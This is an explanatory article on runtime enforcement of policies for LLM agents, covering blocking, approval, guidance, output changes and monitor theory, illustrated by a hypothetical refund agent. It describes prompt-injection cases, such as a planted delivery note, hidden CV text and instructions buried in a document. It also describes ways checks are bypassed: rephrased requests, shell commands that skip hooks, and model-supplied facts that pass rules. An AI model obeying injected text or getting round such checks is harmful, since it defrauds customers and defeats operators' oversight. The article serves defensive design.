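# Enforcement actions for LLM agent policies: blocking, guidance, approval, output changes and shadow-mode testing

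## How an agent's actions can be checked while it runs

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. The tools are ordinary functions that, for example, query a database, send an email or move money. Because the model chooses a tool and its arguments at every step, the agent may do the same task in different ways, so nobody can review its behaviour in advance as they could with a fixed program. Organisations that deploy agents therefore add software that checks each step against a policy, a set of rules about what the agent may, must or must not do. Each rule has a trigger (the kind of event it applies to), a condition, and an enforcement action, which the software takes when the condition holds.

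In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a support agent with four tools: `lookup_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_email` and `delete_account`. The shop has five rules.

- R1: Refunds above $500 need approval from a member of staff.
- R2: Refunds go only to the card that paid.
- R3: The agent checks the delivery date before any refund.
- R4: The agent masks card numbers in its replies.
- R5: The agent never deletes an account.

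R1's trigger is a proposed call to `issue_refund`, its condition is an amount above $500, and its enforcement action is a pause for approval.

### One turn of the agent

A customer writes that an espresso machine arrived cracked and asks for a refund on order 1187. The shop's application assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and a description of each tool (its name, its purpose in plain language and the arguments it takes). The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run `lookup_order` with the order number 1187.

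The model proposes tool calls, and the application runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a document for developers building on the Claude models, explains that the application extracts the arguments, runs the function and puts the result into its next request to the model. Here the result is an order record with a price of $620, a delivery date and the number of the card used to pay. The model reads the record and proposes `issue_refund` for $620, which the application also runs. This loop continues until the model replies to the customer without calling another tool.

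Most enforcement happens after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs. The operator can intervene at that point only if its own code runs the tool. Anthropic also offers tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search and code execution, and these have usually finished running by the time the application receives the response. An operator can leave such a tool switched off, but it normally cannot stop a single call.

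Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open specification for checks of this kind, defines eight interception points. Two are the agent's startup, when software can check the configuration, and its shutdown, when software can write the closing audit record. The other six occur during the turn.

| Interception point | What software can see there | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The user's words, before the model receives them | A request for a refund, with no tool or amount yet |
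| Before the model call | The whole prompt: instructions, history, tool descriptions, earlier results | Whether the prompt mentions the delivery-date rule |
| After the model call | The model's response, with any proposed tool call | The proposal to refund $620, not yet executed |
| Before the tool call | The tool's name and arguments | `issue_refund`, order 1187, $620, a card number |
| After the tool call | The tool's result, before the model reads it | The order record, with any free text in it |
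| Output | The final reply, before the user reads it | A full card number, if the model copied one |

Few products cover all of these. Microsoft's Foundry, a hosted service for models and agents, supports four (user input, tool call, tool response and output), with the two tool points still in preview. A guardrail assigned to a Foundry agent completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so any point missing from the agent's configuration goes unchecked. A network gateway handles the traffic to and from the model and the tools; agentgateway (2026) maps its features onto the four points around those calls and leaves startup, user input, output and shutdown to other software. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that when one agent hands work to another, input checks run only for the first agent in the chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer.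 It therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

The rules a check can enforce depend on what it can see at that point in the run. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM. A user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and a check on the request ends the run before the model receives it. An attacker then rephrases the request and gets past that check. The agent writes code to drop a database, and a later check, which scans the code for tool calls, pauses the run until a person confirms. The demonstration was staged, so it doesn't show how often rephrasing would succeed. Still, R5 is easier to enforce before the tool call than on the user's input, because the software only has to compare the tool's name with `delete_account`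 instead of recognising every way a user could ask to delete an account.

### The decision point and the enforcement point

To check a tool call, a decision point evaluates the rules and returns a verdict, and an enforcement point intercepts the agent's traffic and carries out the verdict. Both terms come from access control. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the enforcement point in terms of a subject who requests access to a protected resource. For agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead places the enforcement point between the agent and every tool, where it can stop the agent from placing an order or moving funds even if the agent was allowed to read the data involved.

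Google Cloud's semantic governance service separates enforcement from decision. A gateway, the enforcement point, intercepts the model's response and sends the proposed tool call, the rules and the chat history to a policy engine, the decision point. The engine also receives the user's current prompt and the list of available tools. If it denies the call, the agent's code receives a denial message with a reason instead of the call. In Google's example, a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order, and the engine rejects the resulting call. The rule is written in plain English and evaluated by a language model, so this engine is an LLM judge. The alternative is a deterministic check, ordinary code that gives the same verdict for the same input, which is enough for R1's threshold.

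A decision point can use only the information it receives. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) write a rule as a function `π(A, P, s*, Σ)` with four inputs: the agent's identity, the path of steps it has completed, the action it proposes, and a state shared across all the organisation's agents. The function returns a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability that the action would violate the rule. Conventional access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, which is enough for R5. R1 also needs the amount and a record of whether anyone has approved it. R2 needs a fact from outside the call, which is the card used to pay. NIST calls a component that supplies such facts a policy information point. R3 needs the path, to check whether `lookup_order` returned a delivery date for this order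 earlier in the session.

In Microsoft's specification, each evaluation is independent, so the application must pass in the session's history as part of a snapshot. If the shop's developers leave earlier tool calls out of that snapshot, R3 cannot be enforced, however well it is written. Even with the history, the check can confirm only that the lookup took place, not that the model took the date into account.

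When several rules apply to one call, the decision point has to combine their results. Anthropic's agent software lets developers register hooks, which are functions that run at set events such as a tool call, and when hooks disagree it applies the strictest decision. Kaptein and colleagues instead combine the rules' scores as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ). For yes-or-no rules like the shop's, the two methods give much the same result, since one certain violation takes the total to 1. With graded scores, however, ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a total of about 0.65, which might stop an action that no single rule would have stopped. The total is a true probability only if violations of the different rules are independent and each score is calibrated, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current implementations often treat the scores as measures of severity.

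### Before execution and after it

Kaptein and colleagues consider the timing of evaluation the most consequential choice in building such a system. In prospective mode, the engine evaluates each proposed action before it runs. In retrospective mode, it reads logs of steps that have already finished, so only prospective mode can prevent harm. If the log shows that $620 went to the wrong card, the shop can raise an alert, try to recover the money and fix the rule. After a call to `delete_account`, there may be nothing left to recover. Retrospective checking still supports audits, and it is the only option for an organisation that rents an agent from a third party if it gets logs but has no way to intercept actions.

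Blocking a wrong action before it runs can help the agent complete its task as well as protect the business. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies small Python checks on tool arguments and database state, and attributes gains in task success to them. A wrong write can silently corrupt the records and make the task impossible to complete, and a check before execution stops that write.

To block a tool call, a check must return its verdict before the function starts. OpenAI's toolkit can run an input check in parallel with the agent to save time, but OpenAI recommends the slower, blocking version where starting the agent before the check finishes would be too risky or costly. Anthropic's hooks can return asynchronously, but by then the agent has continued, so the hook can only log or notify. A check placed after a tool call is too late to stop that call, but it can remove a card number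 or a suspicious passage from the result before the model reads it and makes its next call.

Prospective checking also assumes that every action passes through the enforcement point. Kaptein and colleagues call this an architectural assumption rather than a proven property, because an agent that can run code may contact a service directly or start a process that the engine does not monitor. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a hook that protects a file of secrets from the agent's file-writing tools does not run when the agent writes to the same file with a shell command. The shop's agent has four tools and no shell, so its policy is much easier to enforce than a coding agent's.

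### The enforcement actions

Once a rule's condition holds, the software can do any of the following.

- Block: the enforcement point refuses the tool call, and the function never runs.
- Give feedback or correct: the software returns a reason that the model can use in another attempt, or changes the arguments itself.
- Add guidance to the prompt: the software inserts text that steers the model without preventing any action.
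- Change tool descriptions: the software puts such guidance into the text that tells the model what a tool is for.
- Ask for approval: the run pauses until a person, or an appointed substitute, accepts or rejects the call.
- Alter the output: the software redacts or reformats the reply before the user reads it.
- Log only: the software records the verdict it would have enforced and lets the action proceed, an arrangement known as shadow mode.

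Products use different names for these actions, sometimes confusingly. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, uses allow, prompt and deny, where "prompt" means asking for confirmation, not the text sent to the model. Microsoft's specification uses allow, warn, deny and escalate. Kaptein and colleagues use pass, steer and block. Their "steer" covers both a hint to the model and a request for human approval. Their "block" ends the whole task, whereas a denial in Anthropic's hooks stops one call and gives the model the reason. Anyone comparing two systems that block should therefore check whether each stops the task or only the call. The choice of action for a given rule depends mostly on how much harm a violation would do.

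### Guidance and prompt injection

An operator can change what a model does by adding text to its prompt, such as "look up the delivery date before any refund", and so can an attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes prompt injection as a flaw in applications that combine the developer's instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without direct access to the system plants text where the system will read it, such as hidden words in a CV that tell a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. Google Cloud gives the example of an email that tells any assistant reading it to forward all incoming mail to an outside address.

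A customer of the shop could place an order and write in the delivery notes that assistants must send any refund for it to a different card. `lookup_order` returns the note with the rest of the record, so the note enters the prompt, and the model may propose a refund that breaks R2.

Guidance comes from the operator, who is entitled to instruct the agent, whereas injected text comes from someone who is not, such as the author of a delivery note. The model cannot reliably tell them apart because it predicts the next token (roughly, the next word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Training and clear marking of untrusted passages make attacks harder, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability. Guidance can therefore make violations rarer but cannot rule any of them out, which is why Kaptein and colleagues do not count prompting as enforcement.

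David C advises concentrating on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. For R2, that means a check before `issue_refund` that compares the card in the arguments with the card in the payment database. The wording of the delivery note doesn't affect this comparison, but it could influence an LLM judge, which may read the note as part of the chat history.

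## Choosing an enforcement action for each rule

R2 forbids a refund to any card except the one used for the purchase. When the model proposes a forbidden refund, the software could refuse the call, substitute the right card number, ask a member of staff, or rely on a reminder in the prompt. R2 doesn't specify which. Four questions narrow the choice, but the developers can't answer them alone because most concern the business more than the software.

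1. Can the shop undo the violation? If not, the software has to act before the tool runs, by blocking the call, correcting it or asking for approval. If the shop can undo it cheaply, guidance and a log may be enough.
2. Can ordinary code decide whether the call breaks the rule? If so, use a deterministic check. If the decision takes judgement, it falls to an LLM judge or a person, and both make mistakes.
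3. Does a legitimate version of the action exist? If none does, block it. If there is exactly one and code can work it out, the software can correct the call or tell the model what to change. If legitimacy depends on the circumstances, a person should decide.
4. How much does a false denial cost? A false denial is a legitimate action that a rule blocks. It may cost the agent one more attempt, or it may leave a customer without a refund.

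A deterministic check in code can still give the wrong result if the model supplies the facts. In an example from *Agentao*, a support agent may send a reply to a customer only if the call includes a confidence of at least 0.9. The model writes that value, so a wrong reply will pass if the model is confident in it or follows an injected instruction to write 0.95. R2 is safer because its check takes the correct card number from the payment database.

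Where the choice lies between blocking, asking and doing nothing, a rough calculation helps. Suppose that a share q of the calls a rule flags are legitimate. A false denial costs D, a violation costs H, a review costs c, and the reviewer wrongly accepts a share m of the violations. If the reviewer never refuses a legitimate call, the expected cost per flagged call is

- (1 − q)H if the software lets the call through,
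- qD if it blocks the call,
- c + (1 − q)mH if it asks the reviewer.

In an invented example for R1, 95% of refunds above $500 are legitimate, wrongly refusing one costs $40 in staff time and lost business, and a bad refund costs $620. A review costs $3 and misses one violation in ten. On average, letting everything through then costs $31 per flagged call, blocking costs $38, and asking for a review costs about $6. Blocking is worse than having no rule because nearly every refund it stops is legitimate. The result depends heavily on q, which the shop won't know until it has logged the rule's verdicts on real traffic for a while.

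### Actions for the shop's five rules

| Rule | Can the shop undo a violation? | What code needs to decide it | Legitimate version | Cost of a false denial | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: large refunds | Sometimes, slowly | The amount refunded on the order | Most large refunds | A customer who waits or leaves | Ask for approval |
| R2: paying card only | Rarely | The paying card, from the payment database | The same refund, to the paying card | One retry | Correct the card, or block with a reason |
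| R3: delivery date first | Not once the money has gone | The session's earlier tool calls | The same refund, after a lookup | One extra lookup | Block with a reason, plus guidance |
| R4: masked card numbers | Not once someone has read the reply | A pattern for card numbers | The same reply, masked | A masked order number | Alter the output |
| R5: no deletions | No | The tool's name | None for this agent | None | Remove the tool, and block |

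As written, R1 doesn't catch two $310 refunds on the same order, because neither call exceeds $500. The condition should use the total refunded on the order, so the decision point needs a record of earlier refunds. R4 has a similar gap, because a card number can leave the shop in the body of a `send_email` call as well as in a reply.

R3 is probably a proxy for a rule that refuses refunds on orders that arrived too long ago. If so, code can check the delivery date itself, and the rule no longer depends on whether the model read the order record correctly.

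R5 is the easiest. *Agentao* separates registration, which determines whether the model sees a tool, from authorisation, which determines whether a particular call may run. The shop can use both by leaving `delete_account` unregistered for the support agent and keeping the block in case a later update registers the tool again. Similarly, for R2, the developers can remove the card number from the arguments of `issue_refund` and have the function look it up, so the model cannot supply the wrong card.

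None of the five rules suits guidance alone, but a rule such as "offer a replacement before a refund" would. The shop loses little if the model forgets to offer, code can't easily judge whether an offer was genuine, and a block would delay a customer who has already declined a replacement.

### What a monitor can enforce in theory

Computer scientists worked out much of the theory behind these choices long before language-model agents existed. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program one step at a time and terminate it when its next step would violate the policy. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which forbid some bad thing from ever happening. Write P(σ) for "the sequence of steps σ is acceptable". A safety property then satisfies

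not P(σ) ⇒ not P(σ′), for every σ′ that continues σ.

Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it. This restriction exists because the monitor can't predict the next step and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow an unacceptable sequence on the assumption that the next step will correct it.

Schneider describes each such policy as a security automaton, which has a set of states and, for each state, the steps that the program may take from it. If the program attempts a step that the current state doesn't allow, the monitor terminates the program. His example forbids a program to send a message after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows every step, and reading a file moves it to a second state that doesn't allow sending. R3 works the same way. Its state is the set of orders whose delivery date `lookup_order` has returned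 in this session. A lookup adds an order to the set, and `issue_refund` is allowed only for orders already in it.

Some sensible rules are not safety properties. "Every customer whom the shop owes a refund gets one" is not, because a run without the refund can always continue into a run with it. Schneider makes the same point about a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can block every action except delivery, but it can't make the seller deliver. "Refund decisions do not depend on the customer's surname" is not a safety property either, because it concerns what the agent would have done in other runs, and the monitor observes only one. The shop would have to test that rule offline, with pairs of conversations that differ only in the name. A monitor must also be able to prevent the violation, so it can't enforce a promise to reply within 60 seconds, because time keeps passing after it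 halts the agent.

Among safety properties, enforcing a stricter policy always enforces a looser one too. Schneider points out that the extreme case is a policy that permits no execution at all. A developer can therefore make almost any block stop every violation by blocking more, but this also causes false denials.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave the monitor more powers. Their monitors read the sequence of actions a program attempts and output a possibly different sequence. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, as in Schneider's work. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all of these. They judge a monitor by its soundness and transparency. It is sound if everything it outputs obeys the policy, so a missed violation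 is a failure of soundness. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of sequences that already obeyed the policy, which a false denial fails to do.

Most enforcement actions for agents have a counterpart among these automata.

| What the software does | Corresponding automaton |
|---|---|
| Ends the run | Truncation |
| Refuses one call and lets the run continue | Suppression |
| Runs an extra call, such as a lookup before a refund | Insertion |
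| Changes a call's arguments or masks part of a reply | Edit: it drops the original and inserts a replacement |
| Holds a call until a person accepts it | Edit: it drops the call and inserts it again on acceptance |
| Logs only | Any automaton that passes every action unchanged |
| Adds guidance to the prompt or a tool description | None |

The match is loose for approval, because the person's answer comes from outside the sequence of actions. Guidance matches none of the four automata, because they all work on actions the program has already attempted. Text in the prompt only affects which actions the model is likely to attempt, so every forbidden sequence remains possible.

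Ligatti and colleagues distinguish programs that may attempt any sequence of actions from programs where some sequences have been ruled out in advance, for example by type checking. Monitors can enforce more policies on the second kind. Leaving `delete_account` out of the agent's tools rules out sequences in this sense, but instructing the agent not to use it doesn't.

Extra powers don't always let a monitor enforce more rules. Ligatti and colleagues prove that even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties if the program may attempt anything and the monitor must let each acceptable action through before handling the next. If the monitor may hold actions back, it can enforce any property of a single run by withholding actions until the sequence so far is acceptable and then releasing them. In their example, whoever takes n apples must also pay for n apples, so the monitor withholds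 "take" until "pay" follows and then releases both.

An agent can seldom work with a monitor that holds actions back. The model needs the result of `lookup_order` before it can propose a refund, and Ligatti and colleagues describe interactive programs that wait for a return value as the usual case where the stricter requirement applies. Email may be an exception, because the shop could hold outgoing messages until the end of the run and send "your refund is on its way" only if the refund went through. For most other tools, refusing one call can enforce the same rules as ending the run, and the choice between them depends on how much of the customer's task the agent can still finish.

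The same holds for telling the agent what it did wrong. Schneider considered monitors that notify the program of a violation so that it can try another step, and concluded that adding this option to termination doesn't change which policies a monitor can enforce. For R2, the refusal protects the money, and the attached reason helps the agent complete the refund properly.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a small language for rules like the shop's. A rule can list several conditions, which must all hold, and several enforcement actions. The shop could write R1 like this, with `amount_over` as a Python function that its developers supply:

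```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check amount_over(500)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The language has four enforcement actions:

- `stop` ends the whole run.
- `user_inspection` pauses and asks the user, and a refusal ends the run.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the developer has chosen in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it has violated, and the model plans a different action.

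The last of these comes closest to refusing a single call. The shop would also have to change who answers `user_inspection`, because the user of its agent is the customer who wants the money.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs code, they took 750 risky instructions in 25 categories from the RedCode-Exec benchmark and wrote rules for the categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%, which is below the "over 90%" in the abstract. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where inspection showed that the agent had not written the faulty code the instructions asked for. Without those two categories the share is 91%, which may explain the abstract's figure.

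After reading the code of the 333 flagged programs, Wang and colleagues let 58 run because they could do no harm, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. If the rules had used `stop` instead of `user_inspection`, each false alarm would have ended a harmless run. The benchmark contains only risky instructions, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher on ordinary traffic.

The other two tests gave clearer results. Without rules, an agent controlling a robotic arm carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, but with rules it carried out none in any of ten categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the arm pour liquid only onto listed objects that may get wet, covered 96 of the hazardous scenarios. In eight driving scenarios, rules from earlier work made every run comply with traffic law. Wang and colleagues developed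 the code rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the code results are better evidence that the language can express such rules than that the rules would catch unforeseen hazards.

The paper also tests rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1. These rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the robotic arm, the paper gives 95.56% as both the rules' precision (the share of flags that were right) and the share of risky cases they caught, but it also gives a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the two figures for that share can't both be right. The individual mistakes are more useful to someone reviewing such rules. One rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant, and some rules for code protected only the files that appeared in the examples.

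Checking rules of this kind adds little delay. Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while runs averaged 10 to 25 seconds. These figures exclude time spent waiting for a person or for the model to examine itself.

### CUGA

In IBM's CUGA, the type of a policy fixes both where it acts and what it does.

| Policy type | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Intent Guard | On the request, before the agent plans | Ends the run |
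| Playbook | In the system prompt | Adds step-by-step instructions |
| Tool Guide | In the tool descriptions | Adds advice or warnings about a tool |
| Tool Approval | After the model writes code, before the code runs | Pauses until a person accepts |
| Output Formatter | On the final reply | Replaces or restructures the reply |

Tool Approval relies on the scan of the generated code, while every other type relies on triggers that the operator configures. A keyword trigger matches words in the request, exactly or approximately. A natural-language trigger uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and fires when the request is similar enough to a phrase the operator has written. Other triggers respond to the agent's recorded state, the use of a tool or the application the agent is working in.

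This makes it hard to put a check in the wrong place, but none of the five types blocks a particular tool call outright. For R5, the shop would have an Intent Guard, which a customer might get past by rephrasing, and a Tool Approval, which a person may accept and the operator can configure to accept automatically. The shop would do better to leave the tool out. Shlomov and colleagues report gains of 15 to 38 percentage points in how often the agent completed its task, but these figures don't measure how often it broke a rule.

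### Claude Code hooks

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each hook's handler determines the enforcement action. Before a tool call, Claude Code checks the tool's name against the hook's matcher and the arguments against an `if` condition, if the developer has set one. If the call matches, Claude Code sends it to the handler. The handler can be a script, a web service, a tool on another server, a prompt to a Claude model or a second agent, so deterministic checks and LLM judges use the same interface. The handler can allow or deny the call, have Claude Code ask the user, or rewrite the arguments. Hooks can also add text to the model's context.

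In Anthropic's example, a hook script looks for `rm -rf`, a shell command that deletes whole directories without asking for confirmation. If the script finds the command, the software blocks the call. Otherwise, the script prints nothing, which doesn't count as approval, and the call continues to the normal permission checks.

A small configuration mistake can disable a rule. Tools that reach Claude Code through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, get long names such as `mcp__payments__issue_refund`. The matcher `mcp__payments` matches none of the payments server's tools, because Claude Code compares it as an exact string, so the hook never runs. The matcher `mcp__payments__.*` covers them all. If a hook relies on a tool from a server that has lost its connection, it produces a non-blocking error and the agent carries on. Anthropic also calls a hook's `if`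 condition best-effort and advises developers to use the permission system for a hard allow or deny.

An interface like these hooks would suit the shop best of the three designs, because R1, R2, R3 and R5 all concern tool calls and need different verdicts. AgentSpec's rules are easier for a manager to read, so the shop could write its rules in a similarly readable form and use hooks to enforce them.

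### When several rules match one call

A denial should override a request for approval, and a request for approval should override a permission. Denials come first because, in Schneider's work, a combination of monitors enforces all their policies at once by rejecting any execution that any one of them rejects. Approval ranks below denial because a person who approves a large refund has dealt with R1 and may know nothing about the card. Permission ranks lowest because it means only that one rule allows the action.

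Claude Code follows this order when hooks disagree. It also applies a hook's restrictions more widely than its permissions. For example, a hook for ordinary shell commands also runs on commands that Claude starts through a separate tool called Monitor. According to Anthropic, the hook can deny those commands or have the user decide, but its permissions and rewrites have no effect on them.

*Agentao* arranges its checks in layers, and the first layer that produces a verdict ends the evaluation:

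1. Deny any action on a fixed list of unsafe ones.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool that changes something.
3. Deny whatever the rules for this particular run forbid.
4. Apply the first matching rule from the host application, whether it allows, asks or denies.
5. Apply the first matching rule from the current permission mode.
6. If nothing has matched, ask about tools marked as needing confirmation, and allow the rest.

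No allow rule can override a denial from layers 1 to 3, because the software never reaches the allow rule. Within layer 4, a rule's position matters more than its severity. If the shop lists "allow refunds up to $1,000" above "ask about refunds over $500", a refund of $620 runs without approval. Layer 6 also allows a registered tool that nobody has marked or written a rule for. These are properties of the published algorithm. *Agentao* reports no measurements, and nobody has shown how well operators manage the ordering in practice.

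The other designs settle conflicts less fully. Wang and colleagues apply every matching rule's actions and state no precedence between rules, so a person might have to inspect a call that another rule is about to stop anyway. In CUGA, Intent Guards take priority over the other types, and the highest-priority approval applies when several match. When more than one natural-language trigger fires for an Intent Guard, a language model picks the best-fitting policy. The outcome then depends on the model's judgement, which is a poor basis for a rule like R5.

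Guidance needs no such ranking. CUGA's Tool Guides are cumulative, so a tool's description can include advice from several policies. If two pieces of advice contradict each other, the model may follow either.

After the software corrects a call, it has to run the rules again, because its earlier verdicts apply to the old arguments. Suppose a customer's refund is 480 euros, the model enters 480, and a correction converts the amount to $520. The new amount triggers R1, although 480 didn't. In Claude Code, matching hooks run in parallel, so a developer can't count on one hook to inspect what another has rewritten. Wang and colleagues describe AgentSpec as re-evaluating after each action, but their formal definition applies the matching rules once and then runs the resulting action. Anyone who builds from that definition should check the output of `llm_self_examine` before running it, because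 it comes from the same model that proposed the violation. Two corrections can also keep undoing each other, so the software should deny the call after a fixed number of passes.

### A refund call that matches three rules

Suppose the customer with the cracked espresso machine states the price in the first message and asks for a refund to a new card. Without looking up the order, the model proposes `issue_refund` for order 1187, $620, to the new card. The shop's developers have chosen to enforce R2 by correcting the card, so the decision point has three results: R1 requires approval, R2 replaces the new card with the one used for the purchase, and R3 denies the call because the session contains no order lookup.

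The denial takes precedence, so the function doesn't run and nobody on the staff gets a request. The model receives R3's reason, that it must first check the delivery date of order 1187. The software can add that refunds go only to the paying card, which may avoid a correction on the next attempt.

The model calls `lookup_order`, gets a delivery date, and proposes the refund again, still to the new card. The call now passes R3. R2 replaces the card number with the original one, and the software evaluates all the rules on the changed call. It passes R2 and R3, but R1 still requires approval. The run pauses only now, and a staff member sees a request to refund $620 to the original card. If she accepts, the enforcement point runs exactly that call.

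If the software had asked her before correcting the card, she would have approved a payment that never took place, and the shop's records would show her name beside the wrong card. The software also needs to report the correction to the model, which may otherwise tell the customer that the money is on its way to the new card.

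## Blocking a tool call

In the refund example, R3's denial stopped `issue_refund` before any money moved, regardless of how the model or the staff might have reacted. This is the main advantage of a block. A block still depends on the facts that reach the rule and on whether the rule expresses what the shop meant, and most of the work of building a block is getting those two things right.

### From the proposed call to the log entry

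*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes the sequence for FORGE, a monitor that runs alongside an agent. The same sequence would apply to R2.

1. Intercept the call. The enforcement point suspends the proposed call to `issue_refund` before the function starts.
2. Collect the facts. The rule needs the card in the arguments and, from the payment database, the card that paid for order 1187. FORGE also works out who is acting from validated credentials, and takes earlier events from its own record of the session.
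3. Evaluate the rules. The decision point applies them to these facts and returns allow or deny.
4. Withhold or release the call. After a denial the function never runs, and the model receives a message in place of the result.
5. Record the verdict, for allowed calls as well as denied ones.

Timing can undermine the second step. FORGE holds each call until its session record includes everything that led to the call, because a rule might otherwise miss a result that arrived a moment earlier. The shop has a similar problem with R1. If the model proposes two $310 refunds on one order in a single response, and the software checks both before running either, both pass because neither check finds an earlier refund. The shop should check and run such calls one at a time, or have `issue_refund` check the total again inside the database transaction.

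The log should contain the facts as well as the verdict. If it records only that R2 denied the call, nobody can tell later whether the model chose the wrong card or the payment database returned the wrong one.

### Blocking the request or the call

The shop could also refuse a customer's request before the agent plans anything. This takes little compute, and there is nothing to undo because no tool has run yet. CUGA's Intent Guards work this way, and Shlomov and colleagues demonstrated how rephrasing a request can defeat them. Two problems would remain even if the guards recognized rephrased requests better.

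A request can be legitimate even if the agent's first attempt to fulfil it breaks a rule. The customer with the cracked espresso machine asks for a refund to a new card. R2 forbids using that card, but the shop still owes the refund, so refusing the whole request would be a false denial. A check on the tool call can block the use of that card without denying the refund.

A violation may also originate outside the user's request. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes an example from Google in which a finance agent reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete the drafts in a folder. The user asked for nothing harmful, so a check on the request would have missed the problem, which becomes visible only when the model proposes the deletion.

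Software can block tool calls that don't fit the user's request. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt to derive the smallest set of tools and resources the task needs, then blocks any call outside that set. Google Cloud's policy engine makes a looser comparison. For example, it denies a call to send an email if the user asked for a calendar summary. Both designs assume that the user is trustworthy, which suits an employee's assistant better than a shop's customer service assistant. A customer may ask for a refund to somebody else's card, and the resulting call would match the request.

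Refusing the request therefore suits topics the agent should never handle, while a rule about what the agent may do should be enforced at the tool call.

### Code over arguments and database state

A small function is enough for most of the shop's rules. It takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns allow or reject. It doesn't write to the database or call a model.

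Developers can write such functions in any programming language, but AWS has built a language, Cedar, for the purpose. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how Cedar rules combine. Cedar denies any call that no `permit` rule covers, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. The order of the rules has no effect, whereas in *Agentao* a rule near the top of the list can stop a lower one from applying.

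In Cedar, the shop could write R2 as follows:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
unless {
  context.input has card &&
  context has payingCard &&
  context.input.card == context.payingCard
};
```

The first rule allows refunds in general, and the second forbids any refund to a card other than the one used to pay. The second rule also forbids a refund when either card number is missing, because of its two `has` tests. Cedar can't query the payment database, so the enforcement point has to look up `payingCard` and send it with the call.

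A single `permit` with the card comparison as its condition would also work, since Cedar would deny everything else. But if a colleague later added a broader `permit` for refunds, that rule alone would allow a refund to the wrong card, while the `forbid` version would still block it.

Like *Agentao*'s confidence threshold, a Cedar rule can fail if the model supplies the facts it checks. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and reads that date from the tool's arguments. If the model fills in the date, a customer can get past the rule by convincing the model that the order is recent. The shop should take the date from the order record.

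R5 needs no rule in Cedar, because nothing permits `delete_account`. AWS's gateway also works out which tools the rules would always deny and removes them from the list the model receives.

Cedar has no loops or stored state, so a set of rules can be analysed mathematically before deployment. AWS's analysis finds rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. It also shows whether an edit loosens the policy. In one example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and a developer adds a condition so that the exclusion covers only orders above 200 items. The edited rule now gives the discount to an order for 73 limited-edition items, although its extra condition makes it look stricter.

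Most companies keep their rules in a document written for staff, so someone has to turn the text into code. ToolGuard, from Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM, automates this step by compiling the policy document into guard code attached to the tools before deployment. The agent's software then runs these guards before each call. AWS similarly uses a language model to translate plain English into formal rules, as do Palumbo and colleagues.

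The translation can drop a clause or invent one. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. Mathematical analysis may prove that two rules contradict each other, but it can't replace this comparison because it can't detect that a rule has 90 days where the company meant 60.

### Rules over the history of the session

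R3 depends on what the agent did earlier. FORGE expresses such rules in Datalog, a query language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. R3 could be a single line:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, order), not DateChecked(order).
```

This denies action `a` if it is a refund on some order and the session contains no check of that order's delivery date.

Datalog can also follow data through a session. FORGE stores the session as a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Suppose the shop wants to stop a malicious delivery note from causing the agent to email card numbers to a stranger. It could write:

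```
Tainted(x) :- FromCustomer(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(a)    :- SendEmail(a), Tainted(a), HasCard(a).
```

The first line labels whatever a customer wrote. The second extends the label to anything that depends on labelled material, directly or indirectly. A similar pair of rules would define `HasCard`. The last line denies an email only if it depends on both customer text and a card number.

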